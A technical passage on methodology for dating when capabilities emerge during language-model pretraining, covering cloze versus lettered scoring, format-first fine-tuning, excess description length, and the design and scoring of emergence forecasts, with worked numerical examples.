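| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (how to do everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (which of two words fits a blank) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

These models could use letters to answer the exam questions. But on HellaSwag they scored only nine points above chance with letters, although cloze scoring shows that they usually recognised the right continuation. So F, the command of the format in the simple model above, depends on the kind of question as well as the checkpoint.

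The researchers suggest that cloze scoring suits HellaSwag because pretraining teaches models to continue text. Many exam questions ask "which of the following", which makes little sense without the list of options. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between the formats, but the weaker format often still scored lower even with ten examples.

Cloze scoring has its own biases, including one toward short answers. Suppose the right answer to a question has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a wrong answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. The right answer then has a total probability of 0.016 and the wrong one 0.04, so the raw score favors the wrong answer. Averaging the log probability per token corrects for length and favors the right answer, at −0.69 against −1.61. But this correction can also favor long answers too much, since they may contain many tokens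 that are easy to predict from the ones before.

There is no standard correction for answer length. *OLMES* divides by the number of characters and *Models Know Models Best* by the number of tokens. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, make no correction, saying it doesn't consistently help. Two teams could therefore get different emergence dates from the same cloze questions and checkpoints.

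Wording causes a separate problem, known as surface form competition. Bunn and colleagues give the example of completing "After his model overfit the data, Adam was" when the correct option is "disheartened". A model may assign so much probability to "disappointed", which isn't among the options, that "disheartened" scores lower than a common but wrong word such as "bored". The model is then marked wrong even though it predicted a word with a similar meaning to the correct answer. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, their cloze score for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

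A cloze score can also be too high. Earlier work cited in *Models Know Models Best* found that models sometimes do well without seeing the question, presumably because some answers sound more plausible than others. Scoring the options with the question removed shows how much of a rise in the score comes from this.

### Taking the better of two scores

Some testers run both formats and report the higher score. Across a series of checkpoints, this usually means the curve shows the cloze score at first and the letter score later. Bunn and colleagues object that this practice doubles the number of tests and makes the format a confounder. A bend in the combined curve may only mark the point where the letter score overtook the cloze score.

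Choosing the better format separately for each question is riskier. On a question with two options, a model that guesses independently in each of two formats gets at least one answer right 75% of the time, so using the answer key to choose the format could raise its score from 50% to 75%.

*Models Know Models Best* may leak the correct answer through its choice of format. The paper trains a classifier to choose a format for each question, and lists the position of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs. With this classifier, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 81.2% on WinoGrande, up from about 53% with its better single format. The 8-billion-parameter model scored only 71.3% with its own classifier. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at this task, and a leak would explain its higher score.

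Human judgment did not work well either. The researchers labelled questions by written rules, such as using cloze scoring when an option completes the sentence, and trained another classifier on the labels. Average accuracy was 17 points lower on OpenBookQA and 8 points lower on MMLU than with the better single format. It is safer to keep the two curves separate and determine when the capability emerges on each.

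### Controls for order, labels and format

Robinson and colleagues reordered the answer options to measure symbol binding, but reordering can also correct an accuracy score for a model's preference for one letter. If A is the right answer to 40% of the questions on a test, a model that always answers A scores 40% and may appear to have learned something. If the tester asks every question four times, with the right answer once under each letter, the same model averages 25%.

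A stricter version gives credit only when the model is right in all four orders. Blind guessing then almost never succeeds, but the curve gets steeper for the same reason as with exact-match scoring. If a model has an independent 80% chance of being right in each order, it passes 41% of the questions. Inconsistent answers are also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to use the letters or may not know the answer.

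Unfamiliar labels, such as the Q, Z, R and X that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, test whether a model can connect answers to any symbol or only to the usual ones. If a checkpoint scored 50% with the usual letters and 28% with the new ones, the difference could not come from knowledge of the subject, since the questions are the same. The higher score would still be valid, but the model's command of the format would be limited mostly to the usual letters. A more general ability would emerge when the model could use the new labels too.

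Format-only tasks, such as the color questions described earlier, require no subject knowledge. After a trillion tokens of training, Bunn and colleagues' OLMo model scored 31% on these questions with four lettered options and 97% with cloze scoring. The lettered score was no higher with three worked examples (22%). A chance-level score on a lettered exam therefore provides almost no information about this model's subject knowledge.

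Passing the color test is less informative than failing it, because the answer is in the prompt and the model is sure of it. On a real exam, the model may only slightly prefer one option. The models that did well with letters on MMLU but badly on HellaSwag would probably still pass the color test.

### Teaching every checkpoint the format first

A researcher can try to remove differences in format knowledge instead of measuring them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for finished models by giving them all the same fine-tuning, and Bunn and colleagues do it for the checkpoints of one run, to measure what each checkpoint already knows. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints, but they did so on the task itself, to forecast a later score.

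Bunn and colleagues took ten checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, one every 40,000 steps. They fine-tuned each for 1,000 steps at a low learning rate, using batches of 32 multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Half of the questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, and half from SWAG, which asks what happens next in an everyday scene. They then tested the fine-tuned copies in the same format on these and other benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each.

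The scores of the fine-tuned copies rose steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint on ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, and on a test of social common sense. Letter scores without fine-tuning stayed flat or noisy, with or without worked examples, and so did the cloze scores. The table gives results for the final checkpoint, including versions trained on only one of the two datasets.

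| Test | Letters, three worked examples | Cloze | Letters after SciQ and SWAG | After SciQ only | After SWAG only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 24.4% | 46.1% | 57.9% | 58.3% | 35.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.8% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 49.1% | 35.2% |
| HellaSwag | 23.8% | 39.8% | 51.0% | 33.5% | 52.8% |
| PIQA | 46.9% | 73.4% | 62.4% | 52.2% | 57.3% |
| Colors, four options | 22% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
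| Colors, ten options | 12% | 97% | 85% | 99% | 15% |

Fine-tuning on both datasets beat the other methods on most tests. PIQA was the main exception, and cloze scoring also did better on the color questions with ten options. A length correction might have raised the cloze scores, so fine-tuning's advantage over cloze scoring is less certain than its advantage over untrained letter scoring.

After training on SciQ alone, the model's letter score on CommonsenseQA rose from about chance (20%) to 49.1%. SciQ's science questions and passages can't have taught it much about everyday objects, so the result is good evidence that the training brought out knowledge the model already had.

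Fine-tuning on SWAG probably taught the model how to do the kind of task in HellaSwag, as well as how to use letters, because both datasets require choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene. After fine-tuning on SciQ alone, the model used letters perfectly on the four-option color test but scored only 33.5% on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning on SWAG alone, it used letters less well but scored 52.8% on HellaSwag. If fine-tuning had taught only the use of letters, SciQ should have helped at least as much as SWAG.

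Bunn and colleagues attribute the drop on ten-option color questions to training on questions with only four options. But SciQ also has four options, and training on it alone gave 99%. SciQ's passages, like the color prompts, contain the answer, so it is more likely that mixing in SWAG caused the drop by diluting the model's practice at finding answers in the text.

The color test can't reliably correct other scores for weak command of the format. In the simple model of the previous section, accuracy with four options is 0.25 + 0.75 × KF. On the color questions, K is practically 1, so the 67% after SWAG training gives an F of 0.56. The same copy's 35.3% on ARC-Easy gives a KF of 0.14, and dividing by 0.56 puts K at 0.25. But after SciQ training, where F on the color test is 1, the 58.3% on ARC-Easy gives a K of 0.44. Either the SWAG-trained copy used letters less well on science questions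 than on colors, or SciQ taught the model some science, and the color test can't show which.

Bunn and colleagues also trained the final checkpoint on between 10 and 50,000 SWAG examples, for the same number of steps each time. Scores kept improving up to the largest amount. If the format were quick to learn and the training taught nothing else, scores should have levelled off early. A small model may just need many examples to learn to use letters, but the result doesn't identify a number of examples that teaches the format fully without affecting the skill.

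### The ZGCM-1 probe

*ZGCM-1* (2026), by a team at two research institutes in Zhongguancun, applies a broader version of this idea to a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name. The team tested checkpoints from throughout general pretraining. It also fine-tuned copies from successive milestones on one fixed set of instructions and answers and tested them on several benchmarks, a method it calls a short fine-tuning probe.

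| Test | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU | 44.17% | 72.63% |

Mid-training covered about 600 billion tokens, of which about a fifth were mathematics and another fifth code. The rest included instructions with answers. If the team had tested the saved checkpoints without fine-tuning them, familiarity with such instructions could have caused much of the rise in scores. Giving every copy the same fine-tuning should reduce this effect, so the probe is better evidence of a gain in ability than the raw scores would be.

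However, the team fine-tuned the last milestone for three passes through the data and the earlier ones for two, so the figures don't show how much of the final rise came from the extra pass. The team acknowledges this and calls the curves diagnostic evidence, not a matched comparison. Repeating the last test with two passes would show how much difference the extra pass made.

The probe's "short" fine-tuning probably used about 2.08 million examples, since its final scores are identical to those from a separate experiment in the same paper that used that many. Over three passes, that would be nearly 200 times as many examples as Bunn and colleagues showed each checkpoint. Training on that scale could teach a good deal of mathematics as well as how to present an answer.

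The choice of fine-tuning data also affects scores. In that experiment, the team fine-tuned one checkpoint on examples filtered in three ways, and HumanEval+ scores ranged from 65.0% to 73.8%. Using the same data at every milestone avoids this variation within the series, but a different dataset might have changed when a score crossed a threshold.

Fine-tuning can even hide knowledge. Near the end of general pretraining, the model averaged 59.5% on MMLU without fine-tuning, while its fine-tuned copy scored 44.2%. The tests may have differed in prompts and questions, so the 15-point gap isn't exact. But if the criterion were 50%, only the model without fine-tuning would have met it. Part of the later rise in the fine-tuned score, to 72.6%, may therefore reflect knowledge the model already had when the earlier copy was tested.

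### Counting the bits that fine-tuning supplies

Accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show how much the model had to learn from the fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this. It treats the labels in the training data as a message encoded using the model's own predictions. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. If the model considers four labels equally likely, each takes 2 bits, and a label it predicts with certainty takes 0 bits.

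The model predicts each label before training on it, and the costs are added up. The excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i at the moment the model first meets it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average cost of a label on new test questions once training is complete. EDL is therefore the extra cost of encoding the labels while still learning.

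In an invented example, a researcher fine-tunes three checkpoints on 1,000 questions with four labels. All three end at a loss of 0.5 bits per label, equivalent to a probability of about 0.71 on the right label. In a fourth case, the labels are random.

| Case | Cost while learning | Cost under the final model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the skill and the format | 500 bits | 500 bits | 0 bits |
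| Knows the subject, lacks the format | 510 bits | 500 bits | 10 bits |
| Has to learn the subject | 1,250 bits | 500 bits | 750 bits |
| Random labels | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0 bits |

For the checkpoint that lacks only the format, the loss averages 1.5 bits per label over the first ten labels, then stays at 0.5 bits. For the checkpoint that has to learn the subject, the loss starts at 2 bits and falls linearly to 0.5 over the whole dataset. Both reach the same performance, but the second checkpoint needed 75 times as much information. EDL is zero if the model has nothing left to learn or can't learn anything from the data, so it can be interpreted only alongside the change in test performance.

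Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token falls steadily as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits a skill the model already has, but rises at first when fine-tuning teaches a new skill. They explain the rise with one of their toy models, in which a task consists of many separate facts. A few examples barely help with new questions, and each further example becomes more useful as the language model covers more of the task.

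In their most relevant experiment for answer formats, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs. This reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. The experiment is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

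*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, reports that a few bits from a single example could often bring a model to a large part of its best performance if it already had the skill. Teaching a model a new skill took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. The experiments covered several model families and tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions.

A related approach limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits. That is very little for a subject such as chemistry, so the model must have had most of the knowledge already. But 3,200 bits could be enough to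 teach a short rule, so training only a few parameters doesn't always rule out teaching.

### What the bit count leaves open

EDL distinguishes a little learning from a lot, which isn't quite the same as distinguishing format from skill. Donoway and colleagues assume in their simplified account that a model learns the format quickly and the skill slowly. They recommend counting only the answer and leaving out fixed phrases such as "The answer is". In letter scoring, though, the answer is the letter, so the total still includes what the model learns about symbol binding.

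A small or early checkpoint may need many bits to learn the format. The OLMo model of Bunn and colleagues kept improving up to 50,000 SWAG examples, so a high bit count wouldn't prove that it lacked the underlying knowledge. Measuring EDL on the color questions at the same checkpoint would show roughly how much of the total comes from learning the format.

The count also depends on the training procedure. A lower learning rate makes the model improve more slowly, so encoding the labels takes more bits even if the model reaches the same final performance. Researchers can use the same settings for every checkpoint, but some checkpoints may still learn faster than others under those settings. EDL can even be negative if training continues so long that the model gets worse on new questions.

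No published study seems to have measured EDL along a pretraining run. Existing results come from models fine-tuned from a given starting point, not from a series of checkpoints with emergence dates. If EDL fell from hundreds of bits to about ten between checkpoints while performance after fine-tuning stayed the same, that would suggest that the model had acquired the skill and now lacked little more than a way to show it. The fall could also mean that later checkpoints simply learn faster.

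### Two dates for the same skill

The HellaSwag results show that format-first fine-tuning risks teaching the skill it is meant to reveal. One safeguard is to give the same training to a checkpoint from step 0, whose weights are still random. Anything that checkpoint can then do must come from the fine-tuning. Billa's probes of random networks rely on the same reasoning.

Bunn and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 32,000 examples and found that later checkpoints did better on ARC-Easy. The fine-tuning alone could not explain the difference, so pretraining must have given the later checkpoints either more knowledge or a better ability to learn from the examples.

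The opposite objection is that a skill isn't yet usable if the model can't express it in the required form. Someone who gives a multiple-choice exam to a model that can't answer by letter will get guesses, even if it has the skill being tested. For that person, the low score is accurate, and adjusting it for the format would overstate what the model can do.

These objections concern different events. The unaided date is when a checkpoint first meets the criterion with a stated prompt, without further training. The elicited date is when a checkpoint first meets it after a stated amount of format training. In the previous section's invented run with late quizzes, the unaided date falls between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens. If format training raised F to 1, the checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens would score 40%, above the 30% criterion, so the elicited date would be at or before that checkpoint.

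Both dates are legitimate if the researcher says which is which. If format training also teaches the subject, the elicited date will be too early, but the unaided date won't change. If the model doesn't know the answer format, the unaided date will be later than when it learned the subject, but will still correctly show when it could pass the test without help.

Any report of the elicited date has to include the training recipe, for example "after 32,000 lettered questions from SciQ and SWAG". With no limit on the training, a researcher could teach the task to almost any checkpoint, so the date would be meaningless. A developer who plans to use the model as saved needs the unaided date, but for a dangerous skill the elicited date may matter more.

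Moving quizzes earlier in pretraining would bring the unaided date forward, but it should hardly affect the elicited date if the quizzes teach only the format. If both dates moved, the quizzes probably also taught some of the subject, or the format training was too weak to make up for their absence.

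## What a test of emergence timing must contain

A sound test fixes the skill, the checkpoints and the scoring rules before anyone knows the result. The example here is when the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose checkpoints and training data are public, learns to answer four-option science questions. Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer data for the first 5.93 trillion tokens, partly because it has an outsized effect on benchmark scores and could have hidden the effects of other sources. Because of this delay, the forecaster also knows when the question-and-answer format arrives in bulk.

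### Naming the skill

"Science knowledge" is too vague a capability to date. A usable criterion would be that the model correctly answers at least 40% of a fixed list of 1,000 school science questions. The prompt would contain five worked examples and lettered options, and each question would be repeated so that the right answer appears once under each letter. In the simple model of knowledge (K) and format (F), 40% corresponds to a KF of 0.2. This criterion gives an unaided date, since the checkpoints get no extra training.

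The tester also scores the same questions by cloze and runs a format-only control, such as the color questions. The test includes the worked examples because base models usually need them to produce an option label, as *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That paper uses cloze scoring without examples and picks the option that gives the question and answer together the lowest perplexity.

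The plan has to state the exact formula for scoring answers, because the choice of formula can change which answer is selected. Suppose the score is the average loss over the question and answer together, and the question has 20 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats. A two-token answer at 2 nats per token brings the average to 2.91, and a six-token answer at 2.5 nats per token brings it to 2.88. The longer answer is selected because its average is lower, although it is less probable both in total and per token.

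The form of the test can greatly change the estimate of when a capability emerges. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for invented words, such as "-or" for "big" and "-nak" for "many". The model has to combine two endings in a way the prompt hasn't shown, such as writing "wug-or-nak" for many big wugs. They used several methods to estimate when this skill emerged in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

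| Form of the test | Criterion | Emergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Short codes instead of word endings, four candidates | Above 25% | 0.14 trillion tokens |
| Word endings, four candidates | Above 25% | 1.46 trillion |
| The same, with new questions | Above 25% | 1.79 trillion |
| Word endings, the model writes the answer | At least 15% | 3.59 trillion |

Replacing word endings with codes made the capability appear after about a tenth as much training. Tokenization may explain part of this, since most models did far worse on a Quechua version of the test when the suffixes were joined together, as in normal spelling.

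Yang and colleagues resampled their original questions and put the date of emergence between 1.27 and 1.68 trillion tokens. New questions from the same generator moved the date by 0.33 trillion tokens, outside that interval. A timing test should therefore include a second set of questions that nobody uses until the end.

### Searching the data

The tester next counts how often the format occurs in the training text used between each pair of checkpoints. This means searching for four labelled options followed by an answer, including variants with numbers or brackets, and reading a sample of the matches. Contamination checks don't provide this count because they look for leaked questions. Ettinger and colleagues made their contamination check more precise by matching the full answers to multiple-choice questions instead of the letters A to D.

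The search has to detect even small amounts of matching text, because they can be enough to raise test scores. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B with 3% of the text replaced by documents that had the same format as their test but used different invented words. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the share of correct written answers had risen from near zero to 56%. The loss on general text hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the improvement. The documents gave the model practice at the skill as well as the format, so the result isn't purely format leakage. But ordinary passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect.

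The format also has to match. Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their mid-training data, yet the model did better on GSM8K after they removed the leaked copies. They cite an explanation from the developers of another model, Marin, who had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies using a different format from the test.

### Fixing the rules and the forecast

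Before making a forecast, the tester scores some early checkpoints and continues only if several fall short of the criterion. Five seems a reasonable minimum, because Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning forecasts often failed when only a few checkpoints remained. Some public runs can't meet this condition. Yang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Marin model could already combine the endings at its first public checkpoint, after 2.7 trillion tokens.

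The held absolute threshold described earlier, at least 40% at two consecutive checkpoints, is a good way to define emergence. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score at chance is about 1.4 points, so lucky guessing will not reach 40%. Scores also vary between neighboring checkpoints for reasons other than luck with the questions. Ettinger and colleagues measured this variation on the last 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They then replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could, and dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching which answer they favored.

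The forecaster then writes down the predicted interval, its confidence level, the last checkpoint used, and the conditions under which the forecast counts as wrong. An outside registry should hold this record, rather than the forecaster's own code repository, which *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used.

Another problem with Olmo 3 is that its later checkpoints and training logs are already public, so a forecaster could have seen how the run turned out, even without meaning to. A second person could choose the run and withhold its later scores, but a run still in training would be better. The developers shouldn't see the test questions, since they may adjust the training data to raise the score. Olmo 3's developers took a similar precaution when they set aside four benchmarks and did not test the model on them before its release.

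Researchers who score a test only once can still correct mistakes. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a line of code read a missing field and marked every Quechua answer wrong. Correcting it turned one planned comparison from a failure into a success. They rightly disclose the change, so readers can judge whether the correction was justified.

### Reading the outcome

| What the scores do | Likely explanation | What the tester can report |
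|---|---|---|
| Cloze rises, letters and format control stay flat | The model lacks the format | A cloze date, but no letter date and no claim that the knowledge is missing |
| Letters and cloze pass at the first checkpoint | The skill emerged earlier | "Before the first checkpoint", with no test of the forecast |
| Letters and format control jump together when the data changes | The model may have learned the format | The date of the jump, without attributing it to the skill |
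| Format control is high throughout, letters and cloze cross later | Knowledge has grown | An emergence date between two checkpoints |
| Format control is high, letters and cloze jump when the data changes | The new data taught the subject | A date that holds only for this data schedule |
| Format control is high, letters rise, cloze stays flat | The cloze version may be faulty | A letter date, after checking the cloze questions |
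| Nothing crosses by the last checkpoint | The skill is late or will never appear | "Not by the end of the run" |

A flat cloze score can have a trivial cause. Robinson and colleagues found that the model Codex scored 32 to 44 points higher on Cosmos QA, a reading test, when it answered with letters than when it was scored by cloze. They think the cause was irregular spacing in the answer texts, which only cloze scoring evaluates.

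A jump at the start of mid-training is especially hard to interpret because the learning rate may change along with the data. Walsh and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily to zero during this stage of OLMo 2. On the test with invented endings, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 53% to 64% within the first 5 billion tokens of the stage. Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new data from that of further training, and the falling learning rate is a third possible cause. To isolate the effect of the data, a developer can start two short runs from the same checkpoint with the same learning rates, one on the new data and one on the old.

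A sudden drop in score also needs checking before anyone concludes that the model has lost a skill. When Ettinger and colleagues included special chat-transcript markers in some trial training data, the model began writing them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it scored 46. The model could presumably still do the arithmetic, but the scoring program could no longer extract its answers.

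### Baselines and lead time

A forecast is useful only if it improves on simpler ones. The test should include at least these four:

- A constant date, such as the median from earlier runs.
- A date from the training configuration. For induction, a formula based on batch size and context length exists. For science questions there seems to be none, so the forecaster could predict the loss curve from the model's size and data, then find where it crosses the loss at which earlier models improved.
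- A loss threshold, which signals the skill when the measured loss reaches a set value.
- The date of the next planned change in the data. If this does as well as the forecast, the method may only have learned the developer's schedule.

A test of emergence timing needs more than a high correlation between alarm times and event times, which shows only that the rule puts the runs in the right order. A rule that signals every event ten steps late has a perfect correlation but gives no warning, and the loss threshold in Howe's main experiment was only slightly better.

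The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, compares forecasts even when there is only one event. For an interval from l to u that should contain the event with probability 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the event and the interval),

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the event. Lower is better. Suppose the skill emerges at 520 billion tokens and all the intervals are meant to be 90% intervals, so that 2/α is 20.

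| Method | Made at | Interval, in billions of tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant date | Before training | 300 to 800 | 500 |
| Forecast | 300 billion tokens | 450 to 550 | 100 |
| Loss threshold | 510 billion tokens | 510 to 540 | 30 |

The loss threshold has the best score, but its forecast came only 10 billion tokens before the event, so the only fair comparison is with the forecasts the other methods would have made at 510 billion. If the skill had emerged at 560 billion, the loss threshold's forecast would have missed by 10 billion and scored 300, which is still better than the constant date's score.

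Yang and colleagues report real dates that can be used to try such a comparison. They blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time and measured how much its preference for the right answer changed. Early in training, blocking a misleading example had a larger effect than blocking the word in the question that names the requested ending. Later, this order reversed. The table shows the first tested checkpoint after the reversal and the first with accuracy above chance.

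| Run | Switch | Accuracy above chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 7B | 0.55 trillion tokens | 0.82 trillion | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 2.2 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 0.84 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 2.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.34 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 7.4 |

The switch came first in all six runs, but here it forecasts the date no better than a constant date would. The dates in the third column differ by a factor of about five, and so do the ratios needed to get from the switch to the date.

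Almost all the spread in the ratios comes from OLMo 2 13B, where the switch reversed and then happened again by 0.84 trillion tokens. Without that run, the ratios differ by a factor of only 1.8. A rule that counts only a lasting switch would work much better on this run but fail on OLMo-7B-0424, whose switch became permanent only after accuracy had risen. Choosing between the rules now would mean fitting to six known results, so the chosen rule would need a test on new runs.

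### How much a few runs can show

If a method has a true false-alarm rate of p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent blocked runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The same reasoning applies to intervals. If n out of n contain the event, the 95% lower bound on their true coverage is 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | What it supports |
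|---|---|
| 0 false alarms in 10 runs | A true rate of up to about 26% |
| 1 false alarm in 10 runs | Up to about 39% |
| 0 in 33 | Up to about 9% |
| 0 in 59 | Up to about 5% |
| 5 of 5 intervals correct | Coverage above about 55% |
| 9 of 10 correct | Above about 61% |
| 10 of 10 correct | Above about 74% |
| 29 of 29 correct | Above about 90% |

Howe reports no false alarms for his combined rule in 33 blocked runs. This gives an upper bound of 9% on the false-alarm rate if the rule was equally likely to fail in every run, which is doubtful. Only ten of the runs were a hard test, because they used a language built to trigger false alarms. That language is probably also the closer match to natural text. Those ten runs alone give an upper bound of 26%.

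Forecasts for several skills in one training run aren't independent, because if the model learns more slowly than expected, they may all be wrong together.

### Fitting dates that fall between checkpoints

Within one run, a fitted curve can suggest where between two checkpoints the score crossed the threshold. Yang and colleagues dated emergence this way, by fitting S-shaped curves to their scores. The fitted date can mislead when the scores don't follow the curve. For SmolLM3, it was 7.6 trillion tokens, although a checkpoint at 4.1 trillion was already above chance. When OLMo 2 13B had to write the answer, its fitted curve crossed the threshold at 8.4 trillion tokens, but the data ended at 5 trillion. A report should therefore give the fitted date alongside the checkpoints just before and after the observed crossing, and treat a crossing beyond the last checkpoint as an extrapolation.

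To combine several runs, a researcher can fit a distribution directly to the gaps without choosing a date inside each one. Suppose the logarithm of the emergence date follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A run whose skill emerged between checkpoints L and R has the probability

Φ((ln R − μ)/σ) − Φ((ln L − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a skill already present at the first checkpoint, only the first term remains. For one still absent at the last checkpoint L, the probability is 1 − Φ((ln L − μ)/σ). The researcher multiplies the probabilities for all the runs and looks for the μ and σ that make the product largest.

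In an invented example, four runs have checkpoints at 400, 500 and 600 billion tokens. With a median date of 500 billion, three values of σ give these probabilities:

| What the checkpoints show | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerged before 400 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Emerged between 400 and 500 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Emerged between 500 and 600 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Not emerged by 600 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
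| Product | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0035 |

Of the three values, σ = 0.3 fits best. It puts about two thirds of runs within a factor of 1.35 of the median. If the researcher had left out the early and late runs and used only the midpoints of the two runs with a date on both sides, 450 and 550, the estimated σ would have been 0.14, making emergence look about twice as regular as it is.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make it impossible to estimate how much emergence timing varies between runs. In Yang and colleagues' data, the attention switch came between 336 and 630 billion tokens in OLMo 2 7B, between 411 and 600 billion in Olmo 3 7B, and between 482 and 545 billion in Comma. A switch at 500 billion tokens in every run would fit all three ranges, so the data give no evidence that the timing differed.

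The formula also assumes that every run would eventually acquire the skill. If some runs may never acquire it, as with the smallest models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the formula needs another parameter, q, for the share that never do. The probability that a run lacks the skill at its last checkpoint is then q + (1 − q) × [1 − Φ((ln L − μ)/σ)]. Medical statisticians use the same correction when some patients are cured. Estimating q requires long runs, because a run that will acquire the skill late looks the same as one that never will until it succeeds.

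### A developer with one large run

A developer who can afford only one full run can still save checkpoints more often around the forecast date. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, so 100 extra checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes. Checkpoints that are too far apart can make a test impossible. Yang and colleagues predicted that when they fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on their task, the attention switch would come at least 250 steps before accuracy rose. They first tested every 250 steps, but both changes had already happened by the first test. Testing every ten steps showed that the prediction was wrong, since accuracy rose at step 10 or 20 and the switch came at step 20.

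Small companion runs can show whether a precursor gives false alarms and how much emergence dates vary between seeds. They may not show when the capability emerges on letter-scored questions, because small models often stay at chance on multiple-choice tests. For development decisions on such models, Ettinger and colleagues use bits per byte, measured only on the correct answer. This measure improves well before accuracy does, but it ignores the wrong options. If training makes all four answers more probable, bits per byte fall even if the model gets no better at choosing among them, so a forecast for letter-scored questions can't rest on this measure alone.

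Blocked companion runs are harder to build for science than for induction, because science appears throughout ordinary text. A tester could write documents about an invented subject and include them in only some of the companion runs. Models trained without those documents, in the blocked runs, would be unable to answer questions about the subject, so any forecast that the skill will appear would be a false alarm. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing developers could adopt from his work.

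The developer can also run short branches from the large model's own checkpoints. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts by training a branch on 10 billion tokens, half of them from these questions. Compared with a branch trained only on web text, it scored higher on MMLU (58.8 against 55.6) but had a lower average on free-answer tests (52.5 against 53.4). Adding a format-only control to both branches would help show how much of the MMLU gain came from the format. Each branch uses less than 0.2% as many tokens as the main run.

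A few repeated runs may be available for late stages of training. Walsh and colleagues ran mid-training three times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the results. These runs could show how much data order affects when a late skill emerges, given the same pretraining. According to Yang and colleagues, only one of the three currently has public intermediate checkpoints.

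If the forecasts are recorded in advance, a single run can show that a method failed badly, for example if the skill appears long before the predicted interval, but it can't show that the method is reliable. By the formula above, one correct interval out of one supports only a coverage above 5%, and a single miss could be one of the 10% expected from well-calibrated 90% intervals. A single run also can't show how much the date would vary with another seed, or how often the method raises false alarms. If the predicted skill hasn't appeared when training ends, the forecast was wrong about the date, but nobody can tell whether the skill would have emerged soon, or at all, with more training.
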